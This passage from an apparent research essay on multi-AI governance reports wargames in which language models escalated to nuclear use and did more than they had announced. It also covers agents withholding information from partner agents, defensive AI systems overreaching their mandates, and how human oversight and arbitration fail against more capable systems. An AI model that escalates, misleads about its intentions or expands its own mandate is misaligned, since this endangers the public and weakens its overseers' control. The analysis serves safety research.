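| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Threats rarely worked. Payne could observe the aftermath of 268 nuclear-level actions, and opponents reduced their level of violence after only 25% of them. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing. Their most conciliatory move was returning to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of all actions. If neither player will concede, they cannot reach a compromise, even when many deals are possible. The format may have encouraged the models' refusal to concede,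 because every game ended with a winner and a loser.

The models also made it hard to learn their intentions, as Fearon would expect. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels it usually did more than it had announced. Gemini described its "reputation for unpredictability" as "a tool, not just a trait."

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when the scenario had a deadline. On Payne's scale, where 1,000 is full nuclear war, its highest level in each game had a median of 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Its opponents had come to predict restraint and were unprepared. A test without time pressure could therefore make a system look much safer than it would be in a crisis. But only some scenarios had deadlines, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change.

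Payne also built accidents into the game. Occasionally the program replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was an accident. At least one accident happened in 86% of games. Both times GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war, an accident had raised an already extreme choice to the maximum. Gemini was the only model to choose full nuclear war deliberately. This suggests that accidents are most dangerous when the systems are already close to disaster, and that limiting how far a system may deliberately escalate also reduces the harm an accident can do.

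Earlier experiments also found a tendency to escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a wargame in which AI agents chose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. Every model escalated at first, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in the timing.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models for advice instead of having them play against each other. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. The researchers varied the country being advised and the description of the danger, and asked each question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Most of those GLM answers recommended threatening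 to use the weapons rather than using them. Seven of the eight models recommended these options most often when advising North Korea.

A system's average behaviour can hide rare but dangerous actions. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58% of its answers, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9%. A rival that had mostly seen restraint from Gemini would be wrong to assume that it would never strike.

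The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, changing only the order of the options, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the questions. This limits what mutual inspection could achieve with such models. Even if one system ran a complete copy of another on the exact crisis they face, it might still not know what the original would do.

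## Deadlock, disputed mandates and the last word

AI systems can produce a bad result together even when none of them attacks, deceives or conspires. If each carries out its mandate faithfully, the problem is how the mandates fit together.

### A vaccine plant that could make pathogens

Suppose a provisioning system plans an automated plant that can produce a new vaccine within days. The same machines could make a dangerous virus if someone took control of them, so the defensive system objects. The vaccines would save 10,000 lives a year, and an attack using the plant would kill 2 million people.

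| Chance of an attack per year | Lives saved by vaccines | Expected deaths from an attack | Net effect | If either may proceed | If both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 2,000 | +8,000 | built | blocked |
| 1% | 10,000 | 20,000 | −10,000 | built | blocked |

Under their mandates, the provider counts only the lives the vaccines save, and the defender counts only the deaths from an attack. So in both cases the provider supports the plant and the defender opposes it, even if they agree on every estimate in the table.

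If each system may act on its own reading of its mandate, the provider builds the plant even when the risk is 1%. The defender might then disable it, and the dispute could escalate into an attack. The defender can also overreach, extending its powers beyond what the people who wrote its mandate intended. Fertilizer, drones and computer chips all have military uses, so a system that may stop anything an attacker could exploit might end up controlling most of industry.

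If both systems must agree, they deadlock and nobody builds the plant, even when it would save a net 8,000 lives a year. Requiring agreement favours whichever system prefers things as they are, here the defender. If the plant already existed and the defender wanted to close it, the provider could keep it open by refusing.

A better mandate would let the defender object only when the risk exceeds 0.5% a year, the level at which expected deaths equal the lives saved. But attacks like this are so rare that there is little data on them. The provider may estimate the risk at 0.1% and the defender at 1%, both with defensible models, and somebody then has to decide which estimate to use.

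Suppose a panel of people can approve the plant, reject it or order changes, such as machines that make only approved vaccines. Its ruling also sets a standard for evidence of risk that later plans must meet. After a hundred such rulings, the panel may have done more to define the two mandates than the people who wrote them. An arbiter can become the real ruler this way, especially if it chooses its own cases and its own successors. An arbiter with no force of its own has too little power, because a ruling against the defender takes effect only if the defender obeys.

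Some problems never reach an arbiter because no system's mandate covers them. Suppose the plant leaks a mild virus that makes a few hundred people ill. The defender does nothing because the leak is neither an attack nor a catastrophe, and the provider does nothing because vaccine output has not fallen. Designers could close such gaps by making one system responsible for everything that no other mandate covers, but such an open-ended duty would encourage that system to overreach.

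### Two permits for one parking lot

Veto holders can block a project even when all of them would gain from it. *Symmetric Tragedies* (Buchanan and Yoon, 2000) explains this with a parking lot beside a village. Drivers can always park a mile away instead, and a space in the lot is worth less to them the more crowded the lot is. Let *q* be the number of cars, scaled so that at *q* = 1 the lot is no better than parking a mile away. A space is then worth 1 − *q* to each driver. If parking costs *P*, drivers keep coming until 1 − *q* = *P*, so *q* = 1 − *P*.

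A single owner earns *P*(1 − *P*), which is highest when *P* = 1/2. Use is then also 1/2, and the owner earns 1/4, the most value the lot can produce.

Now suppose every driver needs a green permit from A and a red permit from B, who set their prices separately. If B charges *b*, A earns *a*(1 − *a* − *b*) and does best by charging *a* = (1 − *b*)/2. B does the same, so both prices settle at 1/3. Drivers pay 2/3 in total, and use falls to 1/3. A and B together earn 2/9, less than the single owner earned. When A raises its price, it drives away customers who would also have paid B, but A ignores B's loss.

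| Permit sellers | Price of each permit | Total price | Use of the lot | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 9/10 | 1/10 | 0.09 |

Economists call this the tragedy of the anticommons. It is the reverse of the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse something because nobody can exclude anyone. If two operators can each fill the lot and neither can stop the other, use rises to 2/3 and the lot again produces only 2/9. In this model, two parties waste exactly as much when each can act alone as when each can block the other. The losses are equal only because the value of a space falls linearly as the lot fills. Still, the result suggests that a designer who adds vetoes to prevent overreach may lose as much to deadlock.

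Buchanan and Yoon took the idea from the legal scholar Michael Heller, who wondered why many buildings in Moscow stood empty in the 1990s while kiosks crowded the streets outside. Anyone who wanted to use a building needed permission from several agencies. In Sardinia in 1999, Buchanan heard about an investor who likewise needed permits from several regional bodies, such as the tourist board and the wildlife agency, before starting on a resort.

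AI systems would probably ask for concessions such as a share of computing power, another month of tests or the right to inspect, rather than money. If separate defensive systems for biology, weapons and AI each had to approve the vaccine plant, the plant might be able to meet any one system's conditions but not all of them together.

A and B would both earn more if they agreed to charge 1/4 each, but Buchanan and Yoon assume that A and B do not trust each other enough to do so. AI systems might find such agreements easy, but designers who limit communication between systems to prevent collusion would also prevent these useful agreements. Alternatively, one office could gather all the objections and set a single list of conditions. This would restore the single owner's result but give that office every veto.

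Payment does not work with every veto holder. Buchanan and Yoon point out that a "genuine zealot" may be indifferent to compensation, and a defensive system that cares only about preventing catastrophe fits that description. This indifference would make the system hard to bribe, but also hard for the provider to bargain with.

### When a veto protects the public

Brennan and Hamlin (1994), in *A Revisionist View of the Separation of Powers*, use a simple model of voters, a legislature and an executive to show that dividing functions between branches can systematically work against citizens. Although the separation of powers has almost universal support, they conclude that people who value liberty should generally presume against this kind of division.

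Such harm can arise in the two-permit example because A and B control different steps of the same process, so drivers cannot avoid either of them. If A and B each owned a complete parking lot, drivers could choose between them, and competition would push prices down. Dividing a process among AI systems by stage is like requiring the two permits, whereas having each system provide the whole service is like having two lots. However, competition may also lead rival providers to cut back on safety.

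Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*. They worry mainly about officials who use their power for their own benefit, which elections alone cannot prevent. Separation helps voters if the executive and the legislature have conflicting interests and policy requires the consent of both, because each then keeps the other in check. According to their working paper, *Separation of powers and accountability*, separation can also bring out information that officials would otherwise withhold. The defender, for example, has a reason to publish weaknesses in the vaccine plant that the provider would prefer not to mention.

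The working paper also warns that separation can do harm if it creates a "common pool" problem, in which several bodies draw on the same resource. Suppose the provider and the defender can each order a computing project that is worth 60 under its mandate and costs 100, and their two budgets split every cost equally. Each system gains 60 − 50 = 10 by ordering its own project. But if both do so, each receives 60 and pays 100, a loss of 40. If every project needed the consent of both, each system would refuse to pay 50 for a project that does nothing for its mandate, and neither would lose anything.

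The two theories differ on vetoes because they address different dangers. Blocking a project in the common pool saves money that the systems would have wasted, whereas blocking a car from the parking lot leaves a usable space empty. Whether systems should need each other's consent therefore depends on what happens when they do nothing. A veto over the release of a self-replicating machine does little harm, because people can manage without the machine for another year, but during an epidemic more people die each day that a veto delays a vaccine.

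Designers can also assign the two systems different decisions, so that neither needs the other's consent for each project. The defender might limit the total amount of virus-making equipment in the world and set the safety standard for it, and the provider might decide which vaccines to make with it. Then the defender could not hold up a particular vaccine, and the provider could not raise the limit. The systems would still argue over the limit, but once a year instead of for every plant.

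### Rival armies and coups

Human governments have tried most of these arrangements. Rulers who fear a coup often set up presidential guards, militias or secret police outside the army's chain of command. Political scientists call this counterbalancing, and it is close to having rival AI systems watch each other.

The political scientist Erica De Bruin has collected data on these forces in many countries. In *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), she finds that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who have rival forces. But these rulers do not face fewer attempts, and creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year.

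De Bruin also studied sixteen coup attempts in detail, of which twelve failed. Rival forces might stop a coup because plotters find it hard to coordinate with them, or because the rival forces have a reason to fight back. She found that having a reason to fight back, the motive in Madison's test, mattered much more. A presidential guard expects a new regime to demote or disband it, so it resists.

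According to a review by The Strategy Bridge, her book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), also finds that a second armed force makes a coup attempt more likely to grow into a civil war. The Dominican Republic, for example, had a bloodless coup in 1963, but an attempt in 1965 led to civil war.

The evidence on coup attempts is less certain. Rulers may create new forces because they already expect a coup, and De Bruin acknowledges that her data cannot rule this out. The type of force also seems to matter. New militias and intelligence services preceded more attempts, while new presidential guards and militarized police had no clear effect. A reviewer for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, was already unimpressed by counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups and sees her findings as consistent with that view.

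Soldiers resist a coup partly because they want to keep their positions, but developers generally want AI systems to accept shutdown and replacement. A defensive AI system that did not mind being replaced would lack the soldiers' reason to resist a takeover. Its developers would have to train it to accept replacement by its principal and resist replacement by anyone else, and it would need a reliable way to tell the two apart.

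The danger of adding a new force may also apply to AI systems. In an interview with Hamilton College, De Bruin says that counterbalancing can provoke coups by causing resentment in the armed forces. AI systems may not feel resentment, but one with harmful aims would expect a new checker to get in its way, and its best chance to act would be before the checker started work. Developers therefore have a reason to set up the checks before they build the system that needs checking.

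### Presidents, parliaments and parties

Political scientists have long debated whether the separation of powers makes democracies deadlock and collapse. Juan Linz argued in *The Perils of Presidentialism* (1990) that presidential systems are fragile because voters elect the president and the legislature separately. Each can claim to speak for the people, no democratic principle settles which of them is right, and fixed terms make it hard for either to remove the other. The army may intervene when they reach an impasse.

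José Antonio Cheibub replied in *Presidentialism, Parliamentarism, and Democracy* (2007) that presidential democracies break down more often because they have tended to arise in countries where the military had ruled before, and where democracy is at higher risk whatever the constitution. On this account, deadlock is much less dangerous in itself than Linz thought.

An armed outsider that can end the dispute by force is central to both accounts. The vaccine-plant dispute is worse in this respect because the defender can use force and is also one of the parties. An impasse between two unarmed systems would be closer to the cases that Cheibub considers survivable.

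A constitution can also separate powers and still provide few checks. In the model in Robinson and Torvik's *Endogenous Presidentialism*, presidents have more power over their own coalition than prime ministers do, and minorities have less power than they would under a parliamentary system. A prime minister who depends on several small parties may face more effective opposition than a president whose supporters control the legislature.

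The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes make a similar point about the United States. According to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, they think the framers failed to foresee how party politics could overwhelm the constitution's structure. When one party controls both the presidency and Congress, members of Congress often have more to gain from the president's success than from defending their own branch's powers. The ambition that Madison expected to make them resist the president then gives them a reason to cooperate.

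AI systems have developers and owners rather than political parties. If the company that made the defender also earned money from vaccine plants, it would have a reason to adjust the defender to object less often. It would not need to plant a secret loyalty, because each adjustment could look like a sensible reduction in false alarms. Dividing the work between two systems therefore achieves little if one organization has the right to retrain both. Two organizations with opposed interests would check each other more, but would presumably also deadlock more.

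People may also tire of checks that block too much. Forteza and Pereyra (2017) modelled why voters in several Latin American countries helped strong presidents, of both the left and the right, weaken the checks on presidential power. Voters may accept this, even though it lets the president enrich himself, if they believe the checks are blocking reforms they need. If an epidemic broke out while the defender was still blocking the vaccine plant, people might likewise take away its veto altogether, even over projects where the veto had been keeping them safe. A defender that objects only to serious risks is more likely to keep its powers.

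Clearer drafting will not prevent every dispute over a mandate. According to the law review essay *Separation of Powers Metatheory*, American jurists still disagree, as they did in the early twentieth century, about how much control the president must have over subordinate officials and when Congress may delegate policy decisions. The country has functioned without settling these questions partly because officials work slowly and usually avoid confrontations that would force an answer. AI systems that make thousands of decisions an hour would reach the unclear parts of their mandates much sooner, and might not show the same restraint.

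### Miscoordination among current AI agents

Experiments with AI agents provide more direct evidence about unclear roles and mismatched assumptions. The agents in these experiments share a goal, so their failures are not due to conflict or collusion.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 1,600 records of agents working together in seven software frameworks. It attributed 44% of the failures to design problems such as unclear roles and instructions, 32% to misunderstandings and other problems between agents, and 24% to poor checking of results. Giving one agent the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%. The models studied, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, are now old, but better models alone would not correct a badly specified role.

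*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents from different developers can work together without agreeing on anything beforehand. In one game, the first player sees either a cat or a dog and the second has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can signal by switching a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that the second can see the animal. The players have never agreed on what the light means, so the sensible choice is to remove the wall and collect a certain 5 points. Signalling has a higher expected score only if the players are more than 75% likely to read the light the same way.

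Most models used the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that a light that is on means a cat, while GPT-5.2 thought it naturally meant a dog. Gemini even recognized in its reasoning that the choice was arbitrary. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made matters worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to only 5%, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw.

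More capable models did not reliably do better. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the best strategy, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. Among newer models, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to remove the wall, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2 had. This is some evidence against Hammond and colleagues' expectation that miscoordination will fade as AI systems improve, though the agents in this game could not talk first.

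Hayler and colleagues also gave all the agents the same short text telling them to avoid arbitrary conventions. Agents in the cat-and-dog game then consistently removed the wall. The text reduced failures in five of nine games for GPT-5.2 and in six for Grok 4.1 Fast. But in games where the agents could have worked out a convention as they played, it made them stick to the safe option. A shared rule for resolving doubt can therefore reduce confusion but make agents too cautious, much as a cautious mandate can prevent overreach but cause deadlock.

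Gaps in responsibility also appear when helping has no downside. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of a model exchange information they needed for their tasks, and instructed every copy to maximize the group's total revenue. Sending information carried no penalty. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of what perfect cooperation would have produced, against 50% for the weaker o3-mini and 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When software answered all requests automatically, o3 reached 95%, so it could do its own tasks but often did not send others what they needed. A small bonus for sharing helped the models that had held information back.

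In the experiment, an agent earned nothing for itself by helping, and for some models the instruction to help the group did not make up for the missing reward. A provisioning system that earns credit only for its products might also be slow to answer a defender's questions, even if it is hiding nothing. Its developers could avoid this by counting good answers when they evaluate it. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more helpful.

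Assigning roles is not enough either. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 3,211 debates in which groups of agents reached a wrong answer. The agents settled on an answer too early in 71% of these debates, compared with 20% of successful ones, and kept to a mistaken view of the problem in 60%, compared with 8%. Explicit roles had no detectable effect on how often groups failed. A hierarchy made the agents waver less but did not make them right more often, and groups of seven did not do significantly better than groups of three. Access to relevant documents helped far more, cutting the failure rate from 75% to 36% on questions that required several pieces of information.

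Cemri and colleagues found a benefit from giving one agent the final say, while Pitre and colleagues found no benefit from hierarchy. The two results are compatible if authority mainly helps when agents cannot agree on who should finish a task, and does little when the whole group, including its leader, is mistaken about the facts. An arbiter between a provider and a defender would probably need its own evidence more than a higher rank.

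Dividing work between agents may not be worthwhile for ordinary tasks. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a finding by Xu and colleagues that a single agent with the same tools and information often matches or outperforms a group at much lower cost. Designers who divide authority for safety should therefore expect some loss of performance.

### When the arbiter cannot follow the argument

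Many people would want humans to have the last word when AI systems can't settle a dispute themselves, but a human panel would have to judge between two systems that both understand the question far better than it does. Even if the mandates came with rules of interpretation, as Neyman suggests for his watchman, someone would have to apply those rules to cases nobody foresaw.

Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Oversight of central banks, for example, depends heavily on this similarity. Few voters or legislators understand monetary policy as well as central bankers do, but three controls still work: the bank publishes its reasoning, its leaders answer questions in the legislature, and politicians can decline to reappoint them. If the published reasoning is obscure, the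 other two controls remain.

Rost expects all three controls to weaken together if the authority is superintelligent, because people could not follow its published reasoning, judge whether its answers were good, or tell when it deserved a sanction. The effect is as large as that of shared faults in rival AI systems. If each control independently caught 80% of abuses, only 0.8% would escape all three. If people did not understand half of the issues, and all three controls also failed on that half, just over 50% would escape.

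Rost distinguishes reasoning people cannot see from reasoning they could not follow even if they saw all of it. Better tools for inspecting AI models may solve the first problem but not the second. A Wisconsin court allowed judges to consider a secret computer score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. That rule works while judges can form their own opinion of the defendant, but a panel that cannot assess the vaccine plant for itself will end up adopting one of the systems' opinions.

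The system that argues better then gains most of the panel's power. Suppose the provider is more persuasive than the defender but is right in only half of their disputes. The panel rules correctly when it understands a dispute, and otherwise sides with the provider. If it understands 80% of disputes, the provider wins 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 60% of them. If it understands only 20%, the provider wins 90%, even though the panel still formally has the last word.

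Rost also describes three ways a mandate can grow without anyone breaking a rule. First, legislatures may see that a system does its job well and lawfully give it more to do. Second, the system may go beyond its mandate in a crisis, and if it succeeds, people will probably approve afterwards. Third, complex problems have no sharp boundaries, so a defensive system responsible for pandemics could reasonably treat farming, travel and housing as relevant to its mandate.

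Making mandates hard to amend slows their growth through amendment, and agreeing on emergency rules in advance limits their growth during emergencies. An independent body could rule on boundaries, but it would face the same difficulty in judging a system's claims about what its task requires.

The European Union has tried a weaker procedure. National parliaments can object that a proposed EU law deals with something their countries should decide for themselves. If enough of them object, the European Commission has to reconsider the proposal, but it may keep it. In 2012 twelve parliaments objected to a draft law on the right to strike. The Commission withdrew it, but said this was because the law lacked support among governments. The parliaments had mostly criticized the law's content and said little about who should decide. AI systems with different aims might similarly present policy disagreements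 as disputes about their mandates, so an arbiter with authority only over mandates could end up deciding policy.

Rost acknowledges that his argument is partly circular. Some of his tests require people to understand and contest an authority's decisions, so a system defined as beyond human understanding must fail those tests. He replies that existing institutions do not all fail his tests, so the tests can tell better arrangements from worse ones. But in all of those institutions, the gap in ability between the authority and other people is modest, so they do not show how quickly controls would fail as the gap grew.

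His analysis also covers only one governing AI, which he assumes is at least trying to fulfil its mandate. He notes that having several systems check each other would change the analysis and might remove the single point of failure. Two opposed systems would give a human panel more information, since each has a reason to expose the other's errors. But Karnofsky's worry that overseers would be like children listening to two adults argue still applies unless the panel can check each system's claims for itself.

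People can often check an answer that they could not have found themselves. The panel may be unable to judge whether the overall risk from the vaccine plant is 0.1% or 1%, but it could send engineers to see whether the machines physically accept unapproved genetic sequences, or have an ordinary program verify a proof about the control software. The systems could be required to break their dispute into such questions before the panel hears it. Rost similarly suggests limiting a governing AI to areas where people can judge it by its results. Judging by results would be little help with rare catastrophes, because a plant with a 1% risk would most likely run for decades without an attack and look safe.

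Time limits can also reduce the harm from a mistaken ruling. The Roman Senate could appoint a dictator with full powers in an emergency, but only for six months and only to preserve the existing order. Cincinnatus resigned after about two weeks. According to Rost, such arrangements worked because the dictator had only a limited advantage over other Romans, who could punish him for staying on. An AI system might have no such reason to step down, so a limit that works without its cooperation would be safer. For example, the vaccine plant's machines could run only under an operating licence that expires after six months.

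In some disputes the panel will still be unable to tell which system is right and will have to fall back on a default. If the default is to wait, the defender can win by making every question too complicated to settle. If the default is to proceed, the provider can win the same way. The panel could instead wait when a mistake would be irreversible and otherwise allow a small trial. For the vaccine plant, the trial might be a single production line that makes one approved vaccine under inspection. But the two systems would also argue about which mistakes are irreversible, so people would need to settle as much of that as they can before the systems become too capable for them to follow.
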